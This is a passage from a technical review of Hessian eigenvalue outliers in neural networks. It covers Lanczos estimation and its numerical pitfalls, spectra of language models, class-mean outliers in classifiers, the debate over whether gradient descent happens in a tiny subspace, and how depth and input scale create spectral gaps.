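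*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λ₁/m². For the plateau values of 2.8 and −0.005, a few dozen steps should therefore be enough, rather than thousands.

### The whole spectrum: stochastic Lanczos quadrature

The same Ritz values and weights also give an estimate of the eigenvalue density. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature runs Lanczos from s random starting vectors and averages the results:

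density(λ) ≈ (1/s) Σᵣ Σₖ ωₖ⁽ʳ⁾ δ(λ − θₖ⁽ʳ⁾).

Here r numbers the runs, and δ(·) stands for a spike at each Ritz value, which plots usually smooth into a narrow peak.

This works well for the bulk, where each Ritz value represents many eigenvalues and random variation in the starting vector averages out. Meterez and colleagues found one starting vector sufficient for the spectrum of a 150-million-parameter model. But for a single outlier, pωₖ varies from run to run like the square of a standard Gaussian variable, so it can easily be 0.1 or 3 instead of 1. The Ritz values are therefore useful for locating outliers, and the weights for measuring the bulk.

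### Deciding whether an eigenvalue is an outlier

The BBP equations give the bulk edge in the idealized models, but in a real network one has to estimate it from the measured spectrum. A simple approach is to compute several eigenvalues at the relevant end and compare the gap between the outermost two with the gaps between the later ones, as Sarao Mannelli and colleagues did in phase retrieval.

The gap must also exceed the random variation of the edge, which is typically about d^(−2/3). In the phase-retrieval Hessian with targets cut off at 1, the gap at three examples per dimension is 0.05. The edge varies by about 0.05 for d = 100, which would hide the outlier, but only by about 0.002 for d = 10,000, where the outlier would be clear.

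Measuring on only part of the training set broadens the bulk, just as training on less data would. If the full set for that Hessian has 30 examples per dimension, a random tenth of it narrows the gap from 0.30 to 0.05. A random thirtieth leaves no outlier, yet gives the most negative eigenvalue of the three. Cai and colleagues point out that this downward bias is general, because the lowest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is never below the average of their lowest eigenvalues. One should therefore increase the sample until both the edge and the outlier stop moving, or use the whole training set.

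Comparing eigenvectors from separate samples is another test. In the spiked covariance model, outlier eigenvectors from two independent samples share only their components along the hidden vector, so the cosine between them is about the squared overlap of each with that vector. For the same phase-retrieval Hessian, the cosine should be about 0.72 when each sample has ten examples per dimension and about 0.32 when each has three. Two noise eigenvectors would agree only by chance, with a cosine of about 1/√d. The cosine between outlier eigenvectors can therefore be used to estimate their accuracy without knowing the hidden direction.

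Cai and colleagues compared the preconditioned Hessian of a language model across ten batches at one checkpoint. The top eigenvectors were similar across batches, but the bottom ones were nearly orthogonal to each other, and their eigenvalues varied substantially. For a language model, a negative eigenvalue from a single batch is therefore weak evidence of a direction that the whole data set shares.

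Repeating the measurement with a new starting vector tests only the algorithm, while repeating it with new batches tests the sampling. Repeating the training tests whether the outlier recurs across runs. An eigenvalue that passes all these tests is an outlier, but it may still come from the mean of the inputs or the network's weights rather than from anything left to learn.

### Numerical errors

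The easiest mistake is to stop the Lanczos algorithm too early. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports the top ten eigenvalues of a trained image classifier from ten Lanczos steps on 128 examples. Eight lie between 20.5 and 828.6, the ninth is near zero, and the tenth is slightly negative. The study treats the ninth as a borderline outlier and attributes the tenth to noise in the algorithm. But ten steps always return ten values, and at least one must represent the millions of eigenvalues in the bulk. By the λ₁/m² rule, ten steps resolve only eigenvalues above about 8, so more outliers could lie between 8 and the bulk, whose median is 0.013. The negative value may also reflect real negative eigenvalues, because Ritz values stay within the range of the true eigenvalues unless the arithmetic is inaccurate.

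With more steps, rounding errors cause a different problem. In exact arithmetic, the vectors qⱼ are automatically orthogonal, and the algorithm needs to keep only the last two. In practice, they lose orthogonality as the first eigenvalues converge, and the algorithm then finds the same eigenvalues again. These duplicates, called ghost eigenvalues, can make one outlier look like several. Lanczos never returns the same value twice in exact arithmetic, so near-identical Ritz values with near-parallel eigenvectors are a warning sign of ghosts.

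The remedy is to store every vector and subtract from each new vector its components along the stored ones, as in the pseudocode. Meterez and colleagues found that without this correction, Lanczos lost accuracy after about 100 steps, regardless of the precision. Storing the vectors for 1,200 steps on their model took about 750 gigabytes of memory, spread across 16 processors.

Lower precision saves memory, but whether it is accurate enough depends on which eigenvalues are needed. Granziol and Juarev stored the vectors for Pythia-160M in 16-bit precision (bfloat16) and found almost the same outliers as in single precision. Meterez and colleagues needed eigenvalues more than a million times smaller than the largest. They found that 16-bit storage reduced accuracy and that double precision was no better than single.

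It is good practice to test the whole procedure on a network small enough for an exact calculation, as *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) does. That study also sets very small eigenvalues to zero to remove numerical noise. This step could delete shallow negative outliers, so it is best avoided when looking for them.

### Spectra of language models

The largest model in these studies is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. Granziol and Juarev estimated the spectral density of its Hessian on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using sequences of 64 tokens. They ran ten Lanczos steps without correcting for lost orthogonality because the model was too large for them to store all the vectors. The spectrum had very large negative eigenvalues, which they interpret as a sign that the model had not memorized the text.

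They call the plot "only indicative" because they do not know how OpenAI trained the model or on what data. They also lacked the resources to test how much the sample size had broadened the spectrum. Ten Ritz values are too few to locate a bulk edge in any case. Negative curvature requires only some remaining prediction error, which is normal for a language model on any text.

Rounding is also a concern. They used a step of ε = 10⁻⁴, which changes each of 120 billion weights by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ along a random unit vector. Single-precision numbers near 0.02 are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so if the step is applied as their algorithm describes, rounding would leave most weights of that size unchanged. The result shows that Lanczos can run at this scale, but it is poor evidence about outliers.

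Meterez and colleagues' measurements are much more detailed. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens, with batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. They ran 1,200 Lanczos steps at 10%, 50% and 100% of training, using 10 million tokens for each matrix-vector product. They also measured the preconditioned Gauss–Newton part at the end of training with 100 million tokens, and the results did not differ significantly.

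Far from the largest eigenvalues, the spectrum followed a power law, with the i-th largest eigenvalue proportional to about i^(−0.96) for the Gauss–Newton part and i^(−0.65) for the full Hessian. These exponents did not depend on batch size or preconditioning.

A power-law spectrum has no sharp edge. If the eigenvalues followed i^(−0.96) from the first one, the largest would be almost twice the second, and the second about one and a half times the third. Using the largest gap to identify outliers would then produce one even though the spectrum is smooth. When the spectrum follows a power law, an eigenvalue should count as an outlier only if it clearly departs from the fitted curve and still does as the model and the data grow.

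Meterez and colleagues found a break in the spectrum near the 8,192nd eigenvalue for batch sizes of 1 and 64, so thousands of eigenvalues, rather than a few, are separated from the rest. The model's vocabulary size is also 8,192, and the eigenvectors above the break lie mostly in the output layer.

The spectra changed little between the 50% and 100% checkpoints. This suggests that their overall shape settles by mid-training, but three checkpoints could easily miss an outlier that appears only briefly.

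The most extreme negative eigenvalues appeared after preconditioning. With batches of 64 they were as large in magnitude as the positive ones, and with batches of 1,024 they were significantly larger. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first weight matrix of the feed-forward layers. Meterez and colleagues suspect the cause is neurons that are almost never active, whose tiny gradients bring Adam's divisors close to zero. If so, these eigenvalues are large because of the rescaling, not because the raw loss curves steeply downward.

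Cai and colleagues found a different pattern in preconditioned Hessians. After learning-rate warm-up, the most negative eigenvalue was less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. Only Cai and colleagues used weight decay, which may contribute to the difference from Meterez and colleagues' results. The search method may also matter. Cai and colleagues started their search from the optimizer's momentum, an average of recent gradients, which has almost no component along nearly inactive neurons. Their search could therefore miss the directions that Meterez and colleagues found.

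Several groups have followed extreme eigenvalues through whole language-model runs:

- Cai and colleagues measured both ends of the preconditioned spectrum at more than 3,000 checkpoints, from over 100 runs with 43 to 787 million parameters. Negative curvature persisted across model sizes, batch sizes and learning-rate schedules.
- Ramasinghe and colleagues tracked the largest raw and preconditioned eigenvalues in models with 640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the two larger models, both eigenvalues spiked during the warm-up, and training diverged.
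- Kalra and colleagues followed the largest preconditioned eigenvalue of a GPT-style model. It fell while the learning rate rose, stayed level while the rate was constant, and rose again when the rate fell.

For the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, Kalra and colleagues used a substitute that takes less compute, called critical sharpness. It equals 2 divided by the smallest learning rate at which the next update would increase the loss, and measuring it usually takes five or six loss evaluations. It fell early in training, then rose for the rest of the run. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is a weighted average of all the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it cannot be used to find a gap or an eigenvector. The direct measurements track individual eigenvalues but not the edge of the bulk, so they cannot show when an eigenvalue leaves the bulk.

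## Finding which directions the outliers mark in a classifier

An outlier's eigenvector has one entry for each weight in the network, and interpreting it requires knowing what changes when the weights move along it. Researchers have largely worked this out for the positive outliers in networks that sort inputs into k classes. There are usually about k of these outliers, and they correspond to averages over the examples of each class. Experiments suggest that for most of training, the network does not learn along their eigenvectors.

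### How class averages produce outliers

In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) measured the Hessian spectrum of VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights. On several standard datasets, the number of outliers was roughly the number of classes, for both training and test images. When Papyan measured the two parts of the Hessian separately, the Gauss–Newton part had outliers at nearly the same positions as the full Hessian. The error-dependent part had no outliers but supplied most of the bulk.

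The usual loss for classification is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Let πᵢ(c) be the probability that the network gives to class c on example i, and let gᵢ(c) be the gradient that this example would produce if its label were c. The Gauss–Newton part is then

(1/n) Σᵢ Σ_c πᵢ(c) gᵢ(c) gᵢ(c)ᵀ.

Each example contributes k gradients, one for its true label and k − 1 for the other labels. Papyan (2019) pointed out in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* that the matrix built from these gradients is an average of their outer products with no mean subtracted. If a group of vectors has mean m, the average of their outer products includes the term mmᵀ, which has one nonzero eigenvalue, |m|², with eigenvector m. A group of gradients with a large enough mean therefore produces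 an eigenvalue outside the bulk.

In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, Papyan (2020) groups the gradients by true class and hypothetical label. The average of each group is a cross-class mean, and averaging these over the hypothetical labels gives one class mean for each true class. Papyan uses these means to explain the whole spectrum.

| Source | Eigenvalues it produces | Number with 10 classes |
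|---|---|---|
| Mean of all the gradients | The largest outlier | 1 |
| Differences between class means | The next group of outliers | 9 |
| Differences between cross-class means within a class | A "mini-bulk" of smaller outliers | About 90 |
| Variation within each group | The main bulk | All the rest |

The counts are simplified. Each example's k gradients, weighted by their probabilities, sum to zero, so the cross-class means span at most k(k − 1) dimensions. With ten classes, there can be at most 90 outliers in all, not 100.

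Papyan tested these explanations by subtracting individual terms from the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. The 2018 experiment used a VGG11 network trained on 136 images per class from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Subtracting the class-mean term removed the outliers from the spectrum, while subtracting the cross-class term or the within-group term removed one of two separate bulks. This shows which part of the matrix contains the outliers, but it does not test whether the network needs the outlier directions to learn.

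The class-mean term also has a simple interpretation. Let P_c be the average probability that the network gives to the correct class on the examples of class c. In the 2018 version, which leaves the true label out of each class mean, the term works out to

(1/k) Σ_c ∇P_c ∇P_cᵀ / (1 − P_c).

This follows because the weighted gradients sum to zero and a probability times the gradient of its logarithm equals the gradient of the probability. The outliers therefore mark the weight changes that most quickly raise or lower the network's confidence about a whole class.

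This gives a check on an outlier eigenvector that takes little compute. One computes the k gradients ∇P_c, each with a single backward pass over the examples of its class, and measures the share of the eigenvector's squared length that lies in their span. For a random direction in VGG11 with ten classes, that share would be about 10 in 28 million.

The directions can change meaning during training while their number stays the same. In the 2019 study, Papyan plotted the cross-class means of two large image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, several times during training. The means clustered by hypothetical label in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), but switched to clustering by true class around epoch 18 for ResNet50 and epoch 10 for VGG16. Early in training, the network gives similar outputs for every input, so an example's true class matters little. There are k clusters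 both before and after the switch, so counting outliers may not reveal it.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, changed the labels in MNIST, a set of images of the ten handwritten digits. When they labelled the digits only as odd or even, the trained network's Hessian had two large eigenvalues, although the images still formed ten groups. When they shuffled the original digit labels randomly among the images, the Hessian had ten. The shuffled labels contained no pattern that could carry over to new images, but the network still fitted most of them. So a network that has only memorized its examples can have as many positive outliers as there are classes.

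### A mixture model with known class means

In a real network, one can compare the eigenvectors only with averages computed from the same network. In 2023, Ben Arous and colleagues studied a model in which the class directions are known in advance. The inputs come from k Gaussian clusters in d dimensions. Cluster c has a mean μ_c of length 1, and its points vary around that mean with variance 1/ρ in every direction, where ρ is the signal strength. A larger ρ means tighter clusters.

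The classifier has a single layer, with one weight vector w_c for each class, and the probability of class c is proportional to exp(w_c·x). The Hessian has a d × d block for each weight vector:

H_c = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(c)(1 − πᵢ(c)) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

This has the same form as the phase-retrieval Hessian, but its example weights lie between 0 and ¼, so it has no negative eigenvalues.

They proved that if the clusters are tight enough and there are enough examples per dimension, training brings w_c close to the span of the k cluster means, and the top k eigenvectors of H_c lie close to the same span. The error is of order 1/ρ, and training takes a number of steps proportional to d. The theorem assumes that training uses each example once and that the Hessian is computed on fresh examples.

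They demonstrated this in a run with k = 10, d = 1,000 and ρ = 10. For each class, they measured the fraction of the length of w_c that lay in the space of the top ten eigenvectors. This fraction would be about √(10/1000), or 0.1, for a random vector, but it rose quickly to near 1 for all ten classes. When the cluster means are at right angles, the theory also predicts that the top eigenvector of H_c lies near μ_c, and that w_c has a positive overlap with it and a negative overlap with the other k − 1.

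In the same setting, the ten leading eigenvalues were already separate from the bulk before training. These outliers marked the class directions from the start, and the weights then moved to them. So the presence of these outliers cannot show whether the classifier has learned anything.

### The threshold at a zero start

The 2023 theorems require very tight clusters and do not locate the threshold at which outliers appear. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025), in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, give exact results for any signal strength and sample ratio. Their "effective bulk" solves an equation like the earlier one for general weights, with g = π(1 − π). The outliers again come from the determinant of a small matrix, here with one row for each weight vector and one for each cluster mean. The bulk and the outliers depend on the weights only through the inner products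 of these vectors.

When all weights are zero, this reduces to the spiked covariance model. Every class has probability 1/k, so every example has the same weight, (k − 1)/k², in the Hessian. Suppose the cluster means are at right angles and the clusters are equally common. If we rescale the inputs by √ρ, their mean square is 1 in most directions and 1 + ρ/k along each cluster mean. The signal is therefore s = ρ/k, and the condition for a BBP transition, s > √(1/δ), becomes

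ρ > k/√δ.

With three classes and four examples per dimension, the threshold is 3/√4 = 1.5. The other spiked covariance formulas, multiplied by 2/(9ρ) to undo the rescaling and include the weight, give the following values.

| Signal strength ρ | Upper bulk edge | Outlier (three eigenvalues) | Squared overlap with the span of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.32 |
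| 3 | 0.167 | 0.185 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.83 |

At ρ = 2 the outliers would be easy to miss, because they lie only 2% above the edge. Ben Arous and colleagues plotted a simulated spectrum for ρ = 3 in 20,000 dimensions. It followed the predicted bulk and had visible outliers.

For a fixed signal strength ρ and k classes, the sample ratio must exceed (k/ρ)² for the outliers to appear. With ρ = 10, ten classes need more than one example per dimension, and 100 classes need more than 100. Each cluster contains a fraction 1/k of the data, so its mean adds less to the total as the number of clusters grows. A missing outlier may therefore mean only that there is too little data for the number of classes.

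The classifier can start learning the cluster means without crossing this threshold. At ρ = 1 the Hessian has no outlier, but one gradient step from zero on the whole training set gives w_c an overlap of about 0.62 with μ_c. The gradient for class c is the average of (1/k − yᵢ)xᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for examples of class c and 0 for the others, and this average points partly along −μ_c at any sample ratio. In Montanari and Wang's terms, the cluster means are easy directions, so gradient descent can find them without using the curvature.

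As in the earlier logistic-regression example, the Hessian of a linear classifier at zero weights does not depend on the labels, so its outliers mark clusters in the inputs. Merging ten clusters into two classes would still leave ten directions to find. In the trained odd-or-even network, however, the number of outliers depended on the labels. Outliers may therefore represent something different in a trained deep network than in a linear classifier before training.

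If the weights start as random vectors of length about 1, they can also add outliers whose eigenvectors are orthogonal to every cluster mean. With three classes, a block can have up to six outliers, half of them uninformative.

Some researchers replace the Hessian with the average outer product of the actual gradients. This gradient matrix depends on the labels even at zero weights, and its outliers have different thresholds from the Hessian's. As ρ increases, one outlier for the class's own mean emerges first, and k − 1 outliers for the other means emerge at a higher ρ.

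### Outliers that move or emerge during training

The 2025 paper also tracks the spectrum during stochastic gradient descent, again using each example once. Training starts from zero weights, where the block for class c has k equal outliers above the threshold. Early in training, the bulk stays where it is to first order. One outlier rises and its eigenvector turns towards μ_c, while the other k − 1 fall.

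The example weights π(1 − π) explain the split. With three classes, every example starts with probability 1/3 and weight 2/9. As training fits w_c, the probability of class c rises on examples of that class, which at first increases their weight, and falls on the others, which decreases theirs. The weight peaks at ¼ when the probability is ½ and drops below its starting value once the probability passes 2/3. The outlier should therefore eventually shrink as the classifier becomes confident. Gur-Ari and colleagues observed a similar pattern in two real image classifiers, where the largest eigenvalue rose, stayed high for much of training and then decayed.

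Just below the threshold, there is no outlier when training starts, but one can emerge after training has used some fraction of the data. This is a BBP transition in time, at fixed signal strength and sample ratio. The outlier emerges because w_c has already begun to learn the class, so it does not predict that learning.

These results also use fresh examples for the Hessian. In simulations with 20,000 dimensions, three classes and δ = 4, Hessians computed on the training data looked very similar. Training that reuses data many times, as in the earlier phase-retrieval results, could behave quite differently.

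Outliers follow learning more clearly in the XOR mixture, a problem that a single layer cannot solve. The mixture has four clusters, centred at μ, −μ, ν and −ν, where μ and ν are at right angles. The clusters at ±μ belong to one class and those at ±ν to the other, so no single hyperplane separates the classes. In the 2023 study, Ben Arous and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 20 ReLU neurons on this mixture, with d = 1,000 and ρ = 10.

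In the first layer, each neuron's block of the Hessian develops two outlier directions, near μ and ν. The second layer's inputs are the hidden neurons' outputs, which change as the first layer learns. At a random start, a hidden neuron's output differs between clusters by only about 0.03, while input noise makes it vary by about 0.3. The four clusters are therefore almost indistinguishable in the second layer's inputs, and its Hessian block has none of the four outliers that later mark them. One eigenvalue does stand apart at the start, but only because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have a positive mean. As the first layer aligns with μ and ν, the hidden outputs separate into four groups, and four outliers leave the bulk. The second-layer weights align with the space spanned by these outliers' eigenvectors.

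Some runs ended in a classifier that failed to distinguish all four clusters. The number of outliers that emerged in plots of the second layer's gradient matrix equalled the number of clusters the network had learned to distinguish, from one to four. The weights still aligned with the outliers that did emerge. Ben Arous and colleagues suggest using the count to decide when to stop training. This works only for someone who already knows that there are four clusters, because the network's alignment would look equally good with two outliers.

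According to the 2025 paper, if the number of neurons stays fixed while d grows, the second-layer block remains a small matrix with no true bulk. Its outliers meet the definition used here only if the number of neurons also grows.

### Gradients that point along the outliers

If the weights come to lie along the outlier directions, training may take place in those directions. Gur-Ari and colleagues found apparently strong evidence for this in a fully connected network trained on MNIST and two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They split the gradient into its component in the space of the Hessian's top k eigenvectors and the rest. With ten classes and k = 10, the top space's share of the gradient's squared length started small and quickly rose to nearly 1.

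The top space also changed slowly. After about 100 steps, it overlapped substantially with its later versions, while the space of the next ten eigenvectors did not. For a small step size η, a gradient step lowers the loss by about η|∇L|². They argued that if nearly all of the gradient lies in the top space, a step restricted to that space should lower the loss by nearly as much. They did not test the restricted step, and noted that it might change the spectrum.

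Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran this test. They used a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment. Each network first trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Once the component in the top space averaged more than 95% of the gradient's length, they continued in one of three ways:

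- ordinary SGD
- SGD with each update projected onto the top k eigenvectors
- SGD with each update projected onto everything except the top k eigenvectors.

They recomputed the eigenvectors at every step when projecting onto the top space, so the restricted run could follow the space as it moved.

When updates were confined to the top space, the loss stopped falling in all three networks, and over long runs it slowly rose. When updates excluded the top space, the loss fell as fast as under ordinary SGD, even though the remaining component contained less than a tenth of the gradient's squared length at the switch. Training accuracy at the switch was about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer, so the networks still had much to learn. Most of these runs used the squared loss, but further runs with cross-entropy gave the same result.

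Song and colleagues also found that the alignment came mainly from small-batch noise. When they switched a run from SGD to gradient descent on the full training set, the gradient's share in the top space dropped almost at once to near zero, and it returned when they switched back. Yet the two methods followed nearly the same path through weight space, so the outlier directions could dominate the gradient without determining the run's path.

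Papyan's decomposition suggests why noise should appear in these directions. Under cross-entropy, when the network is fairly confident, the gradient is roughly the sum of the vectors −∇P_c/k, one for each class. Even when these vectors are large, they can nearly cancel over the full training set. But a batch of 64 examples from ten classes contains an average of 6.4 examples of each class, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so some classes are overrepresented and the vectors no longer cancel. This imbalance is probably not the only source of the noise, but it would push the weights mainly along the outlier directions.

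### Why the largest part of the gradient can do nothing

Song and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a loss in two variables,

L = ½(1000x² + y²).

The curvature is 1,000 along x and 1 along y, so the loss is a steep-sided valley whose floor slopes gently towards y = 0. At each step, SGD randomly adds or subtracts 100xy, which averages to zero. The step size is 0.0001.

At the point (0.01, 0.5), the gradient is (10, 0.5), and its x component makes up 99.9% of its length. But x contributes 0.05 to the loss and y contributes 0.125, so most of the remaining possible reduction in loss is along y.

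Over many steps with y near 0.5, the noise keeps x fluctuating around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.011. On average, the slope along x lowers the loss by about 0.013 per step, and the noise together with the curvature raises it by the same amount. Movement along y lowers the loss by only about 0.000025 per step, some 500 times less, but this accumulates because nothing cancels it. If only x is updated, y stays where it is and the loss stops falling.

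The original argument included the decrease in loss from the slope but omitted the second-order increase. That increase is proportional to the curvature, so it is largest in the outlier directions.

*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao, Song and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to quadratic losses with many dimensions. It shows that if the top eigenvalues are much larger than the others, there is usually a range of step sizes in which updates in the space spanned by the top eigenvectors raise the expected loss, while updates in the remaining directions lower it. In the two-variable example, at (0.01, 0.5), that range runs from about 0.00008 to 0.4, so the step size of 0.0001 lies just inside it. The theory assumes that the top space contains a fixed fraction of all dimensions, so it does not strictly cover ten outliers among millions of weights. It also leaves out negative curvature.

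Song and colleagues found the same pattern without gradient noise when they repeated their test using full-batch gradient descent, at a step size large enough to make the weights oscillate along the steepest directions. The gradient again aligned with the top space, but only the updates outside that space lowered the loss. Projecting updates onto the top space also stopped progress under momentum and Adam. Even without the projection, these optimizers put less of each update into the outlier directions. Over the first 1,000 steps of training the transformer, Adam with momentum had an average effective learning rate of 2.66 outside the top space and 0.0004 inside it.

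### Later tests of the two subspaces

Later experiments mostly support this division and show what the outlier directions do contribute. After 4,000 steps of training, *BSFA* (2025) introduced separate scaling factors for updates inside and outside the top space. Scaling the updates outside this space strongly affected how fast the loss fell. Smaller updates inside it made training smoother.

In Song and colleagues' test, the network had already trained normally before the switch, so it could have learned something essential along the outlier directions earlier. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the part of each update that lay in the top space from the first step, training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test accuracy often matched or exceeded that of ordinary SGD, but training frequently diverged at larger learning rates. Updates along the outlier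 directions may therefore matter mainly for stability, by bringing the weights back towards the valley floor. The network may still need to move along a class direction, because the top space changes during training and updates along a direction are no longer removed once it leaves that space.

The split also appears when several machines train copies of a model and periodically average them. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026), keeping only the top-space component of each averaged update made the loss stall or diverge.

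*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) seems to find the opposite, but it defines the "bulk" differently. It reports that a network could not learn when confined to the bulk, but learned almost normally when confined to the complement. Its bulk is defined by the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. This bulk consists of directions in which a small change to the initial weights survives training almost unaltered, which suggests that training does little there. The complement had hundreds of dimensions or more, far more than the number of Hessian outliers. The two results are compatible if learning takes place in a moderately large set of directions, most of which have small Hessian eigenvalues.

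### Reading an outlier as the direction of learning

The experiments conflict with the solvable models about what the bulk contains. Gur-Ari and colleagues used a two-class model in which each cluster shrinks to a single point. Its Hessian has two nonzero eigenvalues, the gradient lies entirely in the top space spanned by their eigenvectors, and the loss is exactly flat in every other direction. Removing the top space would stop learning completely. The Gaussian mixtures of Ben Arous and colleagues also have all their class information in a few directions, and the rest is noise. In Song and colleagues' networks, removing the top space made almost no difference, so the bulk of a real classifier must contain directions in which the network can still learn a great deal.

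The mixture theorems still explain where the outlier eigenvectors point. They concern the current weights, which can lie along a class direction because the network learned that class long ago, whereas Song and colleagues tested the updates that the network makes next. A large overlap between the weights and a positive outlier's eigenvector is therefore a reasonable sign that the network responds to a class, but a large overlap between the gradient and the same eigenvector may reflect only noise or oscillation.

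These results are not evidence against negative outliers, because Song and colleagues removed only the eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues. Any direction of downward curvature remained in what they call the bulk subspace. If a negative outlier's direction had been helping one of their networks learn something new, the runs without the top space would have kept that direction, and those runs continued to learn.

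## Ruling out outliers caused by architecture, data scale or step size

An outlier that recurs across samples and training runs may still be unrelated to a newly learned direction. A network's depth and symmetries, the mean and variances of its inputs, and the optimizer's step size can each open a gap in the spectrum or move an eigenvalue across one. Many of these gaps persist as the problem grows, so the definition of an outlier does not exclude them. Changing one of these factors while holding the rest of the experiment fixed shows whether it is responsible for the outlier.

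### Depth

Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Depth, Not Data* that depth alone can split the Hessian spectrum. They study a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, with no activation function between them. The inputs are whitened, so all input directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. The target is a linear map of rank r that passes r input directions to r output directions, all with strength 1, and ignores the rest. The loss is averaged over unlimited data, so there is no sampling noise.

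Once the network has learned the map, the error-dependent part of the Hessian is zero. The curvature along a unit step in the weights is then the squared change in the overall map. Take L = 4 layers, r = 3, and 10 inputs and outputs. The overall map has 100 entries, and a change to it can connect three kinds of directions:

- **From an input direction the map uses to an output direction it uses.** There are 3 × 3 = 9 such changes, and all four layers can contribute to each. If every layer moves by ε, the map changes by 4ε, while the step in weight space has length 2ε. The curvature is (4ε/2ε)² = 4.
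- **Between a used direction and an unused one.** There are 3 × 7 + 7 × 3 = 42 of these. The first layer discards the unused inputs, so only that layer can start to pass them on, and only the last layer can write to an unused output. One layer acts alone, and the curvature is 1.
- **From an unused input to an unused output.** No single layer can produce any of these 49 changes, so their curvature is zero.

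The Hessian therefore has 9 eigenvalues near 4 and 42 near 1, and the rest are zero. In general, r² eigenvalues approach L, and r(inputs + outputs − 2r) eigenvalues approach 1. Deng and colleagues trained networks with two to seven layers, and the ratio between the eigenvalues in the two groups stayed close to L, even with a tanh activation after each layer. With a single layer, all 100 eigenvalues would equal 1, so there would be no gap.

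Depth determines the ratio between the two groups' eigenvalues, but the rank of the learned map determines how many eigenvalues each group contains. The Gauss–Newton part of a network that has learned only one of the three directions would have 1 eigenvalue near 4 and 18 near 1. With two directions learned, it would have 4 eigenvalues near 4 and 32 near 1. A change in these counts can therefore reflect learning, even though the size of the gap does not.

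This split also differs from a BBP transition. The 42 smaller eigenvalues are equal because the same curvature occurs 42 times, whereas noise spreads out the bulk in phase retrieval. The split does not depend on the sample ratio δ, so there is no threshold at which an eigenvalue leaves the lower group. Deng and colleagues call that group the bulk because they exclude the zero eigenvalues. If the hidden layers also have 10 neurons, the network has 400 weights, and 349 of the 400 eigenvalues are zero. The other 51 all lie outside the usual near-zero bulk.

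The theorem requires the learned directions to have similar strengths. With four layers, the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions) must agree to within a factor of 1.26, so those of the whole map can differ by a factor of at most about 2.5. If a task has a wider range of strengths, the two groups could overlap.

### Input scale and class sizes

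Data can create an outlier even in a model without depth, as the nonzero input mean did in logistic regression. In linear regression with unlimited data and 100 uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1 and mean 0.5, one eigenvalue is 26 and the other 99 are 1. With 10,000 such inputs, the largest eigenvalue is 2,501. Subtracting the mean from every input removes the outlier. An input whose units give it a variance of 50 also produces an eigenvalue of 50, which rescaling the input removes.

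In a deeper network, the scale of the data and the depth interact. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton part for deep linear networks whose layers all share the same singular values. If the inputs are whitened with variance c, each pair of singular values σᵢ and σⱼ gives the eigenvalue

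λᵢⱼ = c (σᵢ^(2L−2) + σᵢ^(2L−4) σⱼ² + … + σⱼ^(2L−2)).

The sum has one term for each layer. If c and both singular values are 1, the sum equals L. If one singular value is 0, only one term remains and the sum is 1. These are the two groups that Deng and colleagues found.

The formula also shows how unequal class sizes can isolate an eigenvalue. If a classifier trained with squared loss fits its labels exactly and c = 1, then σᵢ^(2L) equals the share of examples in class i. With four layers and ten classes, the 100 pairs of class directions have the following eigenvalues.

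| Class sizes | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| All ten equal | 100 at 0.71 |
| One class has half the examples, the others share the rest equally | 1 at 2.38, 18 at 1.25, 81 at 0.46 |

The second data set adds no class or direction to learn, but its largest eigenvalue is separated from the rest and more than three times as large as before.

Singh and colleagues tested this dependence on subsets of 5,000 images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. As they increased the share of one class, the sharpness of trained four-layer linear networks rose as predicted. It still rose with a standard random initialization, where the layers do not share singular values, and with tanh activations. With raw inputs instead of whitened ones, the sharpness no longer varied consistently with class share.

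Raw inputs also weaken the effect of depth. If ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of each of the L layers and c is the largest mean square of the inputs along any direction, the sharpness lies between c‖W‖^(2L−2) and Lc‖W‖^(2L−2). Singh and colleagues found it near the upper limit for whitened images and near the lower limit for raw images. This is probably because the first layer receives the raw input, so the direction of greatest curvature can come from that layer alone, acting on the strongest input direction, even if the learned map hardly uses that input direction.

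The two studies are therefore compatible despite their titles. Deng and colleagues prove that a gap can arise without unequal data, but real inputs can largely hide the factor L in the top eigenvalue. The depth test is clearest on whitened inputs, where a gap due to depth should grow in proportion to L while the number of eigenvalues in each group stays the same.

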